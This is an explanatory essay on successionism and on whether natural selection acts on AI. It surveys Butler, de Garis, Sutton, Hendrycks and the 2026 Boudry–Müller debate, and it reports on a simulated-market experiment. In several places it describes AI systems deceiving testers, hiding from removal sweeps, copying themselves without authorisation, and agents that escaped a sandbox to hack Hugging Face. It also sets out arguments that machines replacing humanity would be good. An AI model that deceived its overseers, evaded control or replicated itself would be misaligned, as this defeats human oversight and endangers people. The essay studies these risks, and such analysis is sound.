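# Whether machines will outcompete humanity, and whether that would be good

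## The argument that machines will replace humanity and that this is good

Successionism is the view that it would be good for machines to replace humanity, or that people should welcome it. This differs from the prediction that machines will take over, which many people make with dread. Many successionists argue that the takeover is coming anyway and that a fair-minded observer would not object to it. Their case draws on evolutionary biology and moral philosophy, and it is hard to follow without a few terms from each.

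### Selection, fitness, moral patients and welfare

Natural selection is the change in a population that happens, without anyone planning it, because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Suppose a dish holds equal numbers of two strains of bacteria, one doubling every hour and the other every two hours. After ten hours the fast strain has multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024, and the slow one by 2^5, or 32, so the fast strain makes up about 97 per cent of the bacteria. When biologists write that selection "favours" the fast strain, they mean only that its share grows because it multiplies faster.

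Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies of itself in a given environment. A bacterial strain that resists an antibiotic may outcompete other strains in a hospital but lose to them in a pond. High fitness does not imply merit, since the influenza virus, for example, is also very fit.

A replicator is anything whose changes are passed on to its copies. Genes are the standard example, but a computer file is one too, since an edit to it appears in every later copy. Hendrycks (2023) applies the idea to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that companies copy the designs that do well and drop the ones that do badly, so whatever helps a design spread becomes common.

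A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike kicking a car, which wrongs at most the car's owner. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the main candidates are pleasant experience, getting what one wants, and goods such as friendship and knowledge. Welfare and fitness can differ greatly. Modern farm breeds of chicken are extremely fit in the farm environment because farmers breed them by the billion, but many people think those chickens' lives go badly.

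### Five outcomes

To speak of machines "replacing" humans can mean several things.

- Being outcompeted: machines gain a growing share of resources or influence at humans' expense, with or without intent. Example: translation software takes most of the paid work, and human translators keep a shrinking remainder.
- Displacement: humans survive but no longer hold most resources or make the decisions that matter. Example: people live on payments from an economy that machines own and run, and no election alters its course.
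- Extinction: no human beings remain, whether or not anything succeeds them. Example: an engineered virus kills everyone, and forest grows over the cities.
- Succession: machines take over humanity's place, after displacement or extinction. Example: the last humans die, and machines go on running the laboratories and building more machines.
- Gradual transformation: humans themselves turn into something else. Example: each generation swaps a little more of the brain for electronics, until nothing biological is left.

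Machines could displace humanity without violence, and perhaps without any machine seeking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, control comes in degrees, and humans can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The paper also summarises a 2025 account by Kulveit and others of how humans might lose control gradually. In that account, which requires no deaths, incentives within the economy, culture and the state draw each of them away from what people want, until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way.

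The meaning of "human extinction" depends on what counts as human. Most people mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres (2025) explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists count humanity's successors as part of humanity, even wholly non-biological ones, though some require the successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which the species dies out forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If machines succeeded us after the last human died, our extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres observes that two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve the species and the other would welcome a superior replacement.

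The choice of definition matters most if humanity transforms gradually. Humanity survives the change on the broad definition, but on the narrow one it goes extinct at some point that nobody could date exactly. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report from a symposium that the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised in New York in 2025, describes both attitudes among the guests. Transhumanists hoped to keep some version of humanity going on better hardware, while posthumanists wanted descendants that leave humanity behind altogether.

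### From Butler to Sutton

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. The English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving and published an anonymous dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 The Press published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

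Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of nature, following the mineral, the vegetable and the animal. He says the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. Because people keep giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that humans will in time become the inferior race.

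Butler imagines machines displacing humans but leaving them comfortable. Humans will be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and will probably be better off than in their wild state, since the machines will depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He even gives the machines better characters than ours, free of avarice, jealousy and guilt. But he then calls for war to the death and the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The tone is playful (at one point he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy most of their machines.

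*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an early-2000s essay in The New Atlantis, describes a group of technologists, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who no longer shared Butler's alarm. It calls them "extinctionists". They expected humans to turn themselves into machines, to lose an evolutionary competition with machines, or some mix of the two. The essay treats their enthusiasm for this prediction as more remarkable than the prediction itself.

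In *The Artilect War* (2008), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist then directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, made a forecast about the disagreement itself. He uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine vastly more capable than a human mind. To estimate how much more capable, he starts with raw speed. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with some 10^4 connections each, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of 10^16 bits per second. He calculates that a handheld device storing one bit on every atom could process 10^40 bits per second, and one the size of an asteroid 10^52, which is 10^36 times the brain's rate. He expected storage of that density by about 2020, but no such device exists. He also grants that speed alone is not intelligence, and he looks to neuroscience for the rest.

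He predicts that humanity will split over whether to build such machines. "Cosmists" will want to build them, "Terrans" will want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" will try to become artilects by adding components to their brains, a form of gradual transformation. Some of the arguments he gives the Cosmists are about value: human preoccupations look petty beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, building artilects would answer a religious longing in a form scientists could accept, and humanity may be a stepping stone to a higher form of being. The others, if sound, would show only that the machines are coming: curiosity is part of human nature, the industry will grow too large to stop, and rival armed forces cannot risk falling behind.

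The Terrans mainly reply that artilects might see humans as pests and wipe them out. They add that nobody could predict the behaviour of anything so complex, and that the Cosmists are risking other people's lives as well as their own. De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions. When he asks his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, the split is usually between 40/60 and 60/40, and he describes himself as ambivalent.

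Richard Sutton's version has no war in it. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he called "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable, and gave an argument in four steps:

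1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Only a common authority could permanently halt AI development, and none exists. Without a halt, research produces minds stronger than human ones, and these minds tend to gain power because intelligence attracts it.

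Sutton's conclusion covers people who have enhanced themselves with AI as well as machines, so gradual transformation would fulfil it. It doesn't mention extinction, and Sutton allows that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but remained uneasy. He pointed out that people would also worry about handing power to a coming generation of humans if they knew those humans would be Nazis.

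Sutton's reasons for hope are separate from the four steps. He sees understanding intelligence as the success of an effort thousands of years old, and he thinks the world is in a bad enough state to make change attractive. He then asks his listeners to set aside being human and take the point of view of the universe, from which he sees four great stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things now give rise to designed entities. He calls humans, animals and plants "replicators" in a narrower sense of the word, meaning that they can make more of their kind without understanding how the result works. AIs are designed, and they may design further AIs without any copying. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or recoil from them, and he wants any change to be voluntary.

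### The composite argument

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by an opponent, uses "successionist" for ideologies that present AI's replacement of humanity as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Mixing these claims is a problem because an event can be both inevitable and terrible. The case's separate premises are as follows.

1. Selection favours machines. In the environment that humans and AI systems share, the machines are fitter.
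2. Humans will therefore be displaced or disappear.
3. Human moral concerns will then have no hold, because the people who had those concerns will be gone or powerless.
4. An impartial judge has no reason to prefer humans. Such a judge takes up the universal standpoint, from which no person, group or species receives favour.
5. The successors' existence would be at least as valuable as humanity's continued existence.

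Conclusion: the outcome is good.

Hardly anyone states the whole argument in one place. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states the first premise almost word for word, that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans", but as a warning. The fourth premise lay behind an accusation of speciesism that, according to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page made against Elon Musk in 2015. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

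Premises 1 and 2 are predictions that events could confirm or refute. Premises 4 and 5 are value judgements, so finding out who won could not settle them. Premise 3 could mean that nobody with power will act on human moral concerns any more, which is another prediction, or that those concerns will no longer apply to anything, which is a claim about ethics.

The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support. If the successors' existence is at least as valuable as ours, a world of successors is no worse than a world in which humans carry on. To conclude that the successors' world is good, the argument also needs the premise that the human one would have been good. And for the outcome as a whole to be good, any harm done in replacing humans must not outweigh the good of the new world.

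Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the rest, as Hendrycks nearly does. He expects firms to hand over more and more decisions to AI agents because their rivals do, and agents under loose rules ("don't get caught breaking the law") to outperform agents under strict ones. Humans would then lose their say over later generations of machines. But he thinks this would be a catastrophe, and he proposes to prevent it by shaping AI agents' goals, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. He treats premise 2 as a description of what happens if such efforts fail.

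Butler's letter, read literally, is a purer case of rejecting premise 4, because it does not depend on finding any fault in the machines. Butler claims to have no doubt that the machines will one day hold supremacy, and he grants them nobler characters than ours. He still sides with humanity, and addresses his call to arms to "the well-wisher of his species".

The reverse combination is just as coherent. A philosopher could accept premises 4 and 5, believing that a digital mind could have a life as rich as any human's and that its not being human would make no moral difference. She could still doubt premise 1 because she thinks machines spread only where people buy, power and repair them, so that nothing like natural selection is working against humanity. On her view, machines will succeed humans only if humans decide to step aside, and she is free to argue that they should. Much of the talk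 that Vox reports from the New York symposium has this form. The successionists there treated succession as a choice, urging people to usher in a successor and hand over the world.

Sutton shows that the second premise does not require the first. He predicts that humans will lose their leading position because intelligence attracts power, and he thinks that designed minds may no longer replicate. Proof that natural selection does not act on AI systems would therefore not weaken any of his four steps.

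## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

The successionist case begins with the premise that selection favours machines over humans, which assumes that selection acts on machines at all. The usual test is whether they meet three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Any population that meets all three will evolve by natural selection, whether its members are birds or computer files.

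- Variation: members of the population differ from one another.
- Heredity: later members resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- Differences in fitness: some variants survive and multiply at higher rates than others.

AI systems in 2026 vary a good deal. Rival companies sell different models, and some developers publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and alter them. But running copies of a single commercial model are identical. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by the developer Anthropic that its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 will stay the same for its lifetime. Two agents that run on it can differ only in what their operators add, such as a memory, tools or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any request).

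Heredity is close to perfect when someone copies a file of weights. It is weaker between model generations, but a developer that trains a new model from scratch still reuses much of the old one's code, data and methods, which Hendrycks counts as inheritance. Models also differ in fitness, since developers run popular models on more machines and retire unpopular ones.

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do many things that few people fear. Hendrycks himself gives the example of web browsers. Chrome gained features that attracted users, its rivals copied them, and Internet Explorer died out. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because the conditions don't specify who or what decides which animals reproduce.

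### How fast an advantage spreads

Suppose a population contains only two types, each growing at a constant rate. Let x be the share of the faster type, and let s be the difference between the two growth rates, which biologists call the selection coefficient. Then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

The left side is the rate at which the faster type's share grows. Growth is slow when x is near 0, because few copies exist to multiply, and when x is near 1, because few rivals remain to replace. With s = 0.1, a type that holds 1 per cent of the population gains about 0.1 percentage points per unit of time, while a type that holds half gains 2.5 points.

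The ratio of the two types, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially, as e^(st). When the faster type goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, this ratio rises from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln(9,801)/s, or about 9.19/s, which is about 92 units of time when s = 0.1 and about 18 when s = 0.5. Half of that time passes before the faster type reaches 50 per cent, so a takeover can be well advanced while the type is still rare.

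If s is 0.1 per year, the takeover lasts most of a century, but if s is 0.1 per week, it lasts less than two years. Hendrycks relies on this difference when he argues that AI systems could evolve quickly. A human generation takes decades, and he thinks AI systems could one day pass through several generations in minutes.

The equation is the same whichever trait gives the faster type its advantage. A model that spreads by deceiving its users would follow the same curve as one that spreads because it is honest and customers trust it, provided s is the same. The equation describes variants within one population, such as two AI models competing for the same customers. Competition between AI systems and humans needs a separate argument, because the two multiply by different means. Outside a laboratory, s seldom stays constant, since a new law or a change in prices can turn an advantage into a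 disadvantage.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish machines

Hendrycks's 2023 paper, from which the present debate descends, is an attempt to say which traits would win. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Firms and armed forces compete, and those that hand more work to AI systems gain on those that hand over less.
2. This produces many different AI agents. Developers base new ones on old ones, and some designs spread faster than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.
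3. Some of the traits that help a design spread are bad for people. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and a system that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.
4. In animals, selection produces altruism only in special circumstances, for instance when the helper and the helped are relatives or can return each other's favours. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold between humans and AI systems far more capable than they are.
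5. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and humans will lose control of what comes after them.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a thing spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother then becomes ready to mate again, so genes for this behaviour spread without any lion understanding why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* stretches the term further, counting an AI system's behaviour as selfish if it helps people develop a more intelligent system that happens to be harder for them to interpret, because this reduces human control.

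The wide definition makes the conclusion easier to reach and less alarming. Translation software that takes work from translators is selfish by this standard, even if it does what its owner wants and anyone can turn it off. Expecting a machine to fight for its survival requires some further reason.

Hendrycks has evidence that competition can erode a safety property without anyone intending to remove it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a program learns from data or practice, because it performed better and worked for many more tasks, but they gave up much of their ability to understand the resulting programs. This fits the first three steps, but the programs that replaced Deep Blue had no stronger tendency to preserve themselves.

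### Domestication and degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he shows that it applies to AI, he means any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. When he predicts that AI will be selfish, he draws on wild animals, whose selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from mating.

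Hendrycks remarks in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

Their test for domestication is control of reproduction. Sheep are domesticated because farmers decide which of them breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, and an animal population that escapes and breeds on its own has gone feral. By this test AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed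 AI systems for killing.

Boudry and Friederich also treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from a few parents, variations are small, and nobody directs them. AI development differs in all three respects. Engineers make large changes on purpose, with some understanding of what the changes will do, and they borrow techniques from rival products, so one system can inherit from many others. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection has much less effect on such a population.

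A clever AI system might work out what its breeders want and fake it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the scenario cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a weaker one to the claim that selection preserves it. Some theorists expect advanced AI to seek self-preservation and resources because these help with almost any goal. The paper explicitly sets aside this argument, known as instrumental convergence. If these theorists are right, selfishness would have a source other than selection, and breeders who removed only the selfish systems they caught would leave the ones that are better at deceiving them.

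The two philosophers accept one part of Hendrycks's case, that superintelligent AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

Virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry addressed the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define "evolvable AI" as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

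Experiments with digital organisms give an idea of the ecosystem scenario. In a program called Tierra, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites that lived off those parasites. Tierra's organisms never left their sandbox, a part of a computer from which programs cannot reach anything else.

So far this matches the distinction between domesticated and feral. The disagreement is over how long breeders can stay in charge. People have bred livestock for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect a farmer's ability to decide which animals mate, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that the more intelligent the systems become, the better they will be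 at deceiving people and escaping control.

Müller and his co-authors add that imperfect control selects for agents that resist it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each sweep for runaway AI agents destroys 99 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 90 per cent of a variant that hides better. The variant is then ten times as likely to survive a sweep. If it starts as one agent in a thousand and nothing else changes, it will make up about half of the survivors after three sweeps. Such a variant need not be intelligent. The institute's example is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

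Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares the mixing of AI lineages to the way bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, without having to wait for the right mutation. A language model might likewise predict which functions it needs to survive, then find the code and add it. Boudry and Friederich are right that such borrowing makes evolution less like the textbook case, but it can also make evolution faster, as it does in bacteria.

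Boudry published his answer in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS printed a condensed version in July. The longest version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies to the point about cognitive ability with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected these for ability for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before. Boudry argues that a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

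The chess example shows that ability can grow without any wish to escape, but a chess program can only play chess. An agent that writes software and operates servers practises the skills it would need to escape, so its breeders could have less control over it even if it wanted nothing.

The two sides also disagree about how to classify current AI development. Müller and his co-authors think it is moving towards an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce offspring. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that decide which agents are better. Another example is the spread of open-weight models, which users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and select for whatever they like, including the ability to evade filters. Boudry calls this breeding with many breeders, which is how most crops and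 dogs came about. If a company breeds an AI system for addictiveness, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, the harm still comes from human intentions.

That is true, and it is evidence against the claim that selection is blind. It is weaker evidence that humans are in control, because thousands of breeders pursuing their own goals can produce a population that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich themselves raise the possibility that market competition could have this result.

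Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems grow more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a tester who tries it 10,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, yet 100 million uses would produce about a hundred failures.

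Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing of genetics. That is true, but a fault that appears once in a million occasions matters little in a dog and more in software, because every copy of a model shares it.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. Boudry writes that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. The markings on a moth's wings fool predators because moths with such markings left more offspring. In Boudry's view, the number of future copies of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Its apparent deception imitates the deceptive people in its training data, and developers select against it when they see it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over humans wherever it came from. Boudry's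 account also seems to fit a model already in use better than one still under evaluation. If developers keep the version that passes their tests, fooling the testers affects how many copies a version will have.

The dispute is partly about policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

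If such agents did get loose, Boudry would expect an arms race like the long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt the feral ones. He concedes that humans are an exception to his rule about predators and parasites, because they drove many large animals to extinction. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might replace humans or at least dominate them, and the human exception is the case most like this, since an unusually intelligent species was competing with less intelligent ones. Boudry answers that feral AI systems, unlike those hunters, would face rivals as clever as themselves.

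### Evolving agents in a simulated market

Most of this dispute rests on analogies. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for a model instead. The selection equation is such a model, but it gives a forecast only if someone can name a trait and supply its value of s. Pilgrim and colleagues also complain that arguments about AI evolution are mostly abstract, and offer a small experiment.

The experiment used populations of twenty agents, all of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one used by the five most profitable survivors. Claude reworded the prompts,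 with instructions to vary the text but no information about what was profitable. The agents never learned the rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not scheme.

The researchers compared two markets and a neutral condition, running each ten times for 25 rounds. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to get 80 per cent right to break even. The other did not penalise mistakes but charged one unit for every token, a short piece of text, that an agent wrote. The average agent in this second market began by writing 309 tokens a round. At that rate it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In the neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

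| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Opposite traits spread in the two markets. Under fines, prompts came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Under token charges, they included "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Rewording might change prompts in some direction even without selection, so the neutral condition served as a baseline. The upward drift in that condition was not statistically significant, but it may reflect a slight bias towards longer and more careful prompts. Compared with this baseline, three of the four changes in the two markets were due to selection. The exception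 was the rise in tokens under fines.

The collapse in accuracy is the most interesting result, because no rule penalised accuracy. The Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a population, explains how this can happen. If offspring inherit a trait z exactly, the change in its average over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

where w is fitness, w̄ is average fitness and Cov(w, z) measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. A trait will therefore decline if the fittest individuals happen to have less of it, even if the trait itself does them no harm. Claude does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, and across all the agents the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. The charge for tokens removed the agents that showed their working, and accuracy fell with them.

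By Boudry's test this was breeding, since the researchers wrote the rules for which prompts to copy. But nobody was breeding for wrong answers, so the experiment supports Müller and colleagues to the extent that it shows selection for one trait can change another. It doesn't show whether selecting AI systems for ability makes them harder to control. Pilgrim and colleagues used a single model and a simple arithmetic task, and they chose a correlation they already knew about. They also accept that agents that perform badly would be less likely to succeed where customers check the work, though in some fields customers can't or don't.

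### Self-copying and the attack on Hugging Face

Feral evolution would require AI systems to reproduce without human help. Müller and colleagues report that in recent tests, AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines without authorisation. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario.

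Copying is only one ingredient. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose that regulators check an AI system for five properties:

- it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- something introduces variation, such as rewriting or further training;
- some pressure decides which versions last, such as market performance or success in evading removal;
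- it can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

The replication tests bear on the first and last of these. A model that makes exact copies of itself produces no variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this class because they spread without mutating. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. These revisions provide lasting variation, but the agent does not reproduce by making them. Selection would begin only if the agents in one population could both copy and revise themselves, and differed in how well they did so.

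In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack showed that agents can do serious harm that nobody authorised, and that a sandbox may not hold them. One reader, commenting on Boudry's second essay, took it as proof that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed. But for feral evolution, the agents would also have to leave copies that lasted beyond the attack and passed on their differences, and some of those differences would have to make further copies more likely.

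The distinction offers limited comfort. Boudry and Friederich stress that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without any Darwinian process behind it.

### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Hendrycks, his critics and the PNAS paper all treat humans and AI systems as separate populations. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether the two might instead merge into one. Such mergers have happened before. The complex cells of plants and animals descend from two free-living microbes that combined, and selection now acts on the whole cell. Mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of our cells, still carry some bacterial DNA.

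For the same to happen with humans and AI, the combinations themselves would have to meet Lewontin's conditions. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* states that human–AI systems would need to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. It is unclear how they would begin to reproduce, because reproduction is a complicated ability that normally evolves by selection, and selection cannot act on combinations that do not yet reproduce.

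Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the environment can at first cause groups to reproduce, a process he calls ecological scaffolding. He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, which looked yellow when mixed in equal numbers. Researchers put mixed communities into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used samples from each to start two new wells. Both strains persisted under this selection, but when the researchers picked the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. Although the bacteria had no tendency to stay together, selection acted on whole communities because the experimenters made the communities reproduce.

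Rainey imagines a society that requires everyone to carry an AI device, and in which parents' devices pass their algorithms on to their children's. Children already resemble their parents genetically. If some pairings of person and device led to more offspring than others, selection could act on the pairs, and over time person and device would come to depend more on each other. Rainey thinks this could happen without anyone intending it, and he worries that someone might engineer it for bad ends. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that he and Hochberg already see mechanisms of this kind at work, such as AI systems influencing people's choice of partner.

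If AI systems influenced who has children with whom, they would affect human fitness. But children do not currently inherit their parents' AI systems, and people replace their own every few years. Many families also use the same few commercial models, so the AI in a human-AI pair differs little between households.

A merger would make it less accurate to say that machines were outcompeting humans, because the two would succeed or fail together. But people might not be in charge. In the paper's announcement on idw, a German science news service, the researchers observe that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. A mitochondrion, for example, shares in the success of its cell but can no longer live outside it.

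Such a merger would also be slow if it depended on births. If a human generation lasts 25 years and a new kind of pairing has an advantage of s = 0.1 per generation, it would take about 2,300 years to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Even with s = 0.5, it would take about 460 years.

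## Whether culture and technology evolve apart from human interests

Culture can spread much faster than inherited traits, which can take centuries to cross a population. Some writers therefore expect culture, rather than biology, to produce humanity's replacement. They argue that ideas and techniques evolve through their own selection process, which need not benefit people and which machines could one day continue alone.

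### Memes and their carriers

The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that genes are not the only replicators, since people also copy songs, habits and skills from one another. He called a unit of culture that is copied in this way a "meme". The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues in *Memetics does provide a useful way* that memes meet the same conditions for selection as genes, because people copy them, alter them by mistake or by combining them, and choose which ones to copy.

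A meme's fitness depends on how many more people adopt it, so a meme can be fit without benefiting them. Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, counts bogus medical treatments among memes. Bloodletting, a famous example, mostly weakened patients, yet European doctors used it for some two thousand years to treat fevers and much else. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people with a certain fever recover without treatment, and only 70 recover if a doctor bleeds them. The treatment kills ten people, but the 70 survivors are likely to credit it for their recovery. If each of them persuades two others to try it when they fall ill, 100 treatments lead to 140 more, and the practice spreads even though everyone would be better off without it.

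A gene that killed its carriers in childhood would usually die with them, because genes pass from parent to child. Bloodletting could pass between strangers, so it could spread even if it left its adopters with fewer children. Many memes do help people, such as recipes for bread, which spread because bread is good to eat.

Culture can therefore evolve against human interests without machines. But people were still selecting which practices to keep, and they could change their minds. Doctors largely gave up bloodletting in the nineteenth century, partly because some had begun to count how many patients died. The takeover argument is about what would happen if people no longer made these selections.

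### Genetic takeover

The argument began as a theory about the origin of life. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith thought that DNA and RNA were too complicated to have been the first genes, and suggested that clay came before them. His "genetic takeover" has four steps.

1. Clay crystals grow, break and grow again, and each piece passes on the pattern of flaws in its structure.
2. Some patterns multiply faster because they help to form organic molecules that benefit the crystal.
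3. Some of these molecules become able to copy themselves.
4. The new molecules store information more efficiently than clay does, and replace it.

In a takeover, one replicator builds the next and then disappears. Few scientists now accept A. G. Cairns-Smith's claim that the first replicator was clay. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of other writers' comments on the theory, quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith and his co-author Szathmáry, who rejected it because nobody had convincingly shown that clay has heredity. It also quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who agrees that the evidence is thin but calls the basic principle of takeover sound. That principle does not depend on clay. Many biologists think DNA took over from RNA, and *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2015) simulated how. In its model, a moderately powerful RNA enzyme could set off the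 change, though the change stayed small and unstable unless the researchers altered other settings.

Hans Moravec applied the idea to the present in *Mind Children* (1988). People once inherited almost everything through their genes, but they now also depend on a growing body of culture kept in brains, libraries and computers. Moravec accepted that this culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but he expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he says DNA will then be "out of a job".

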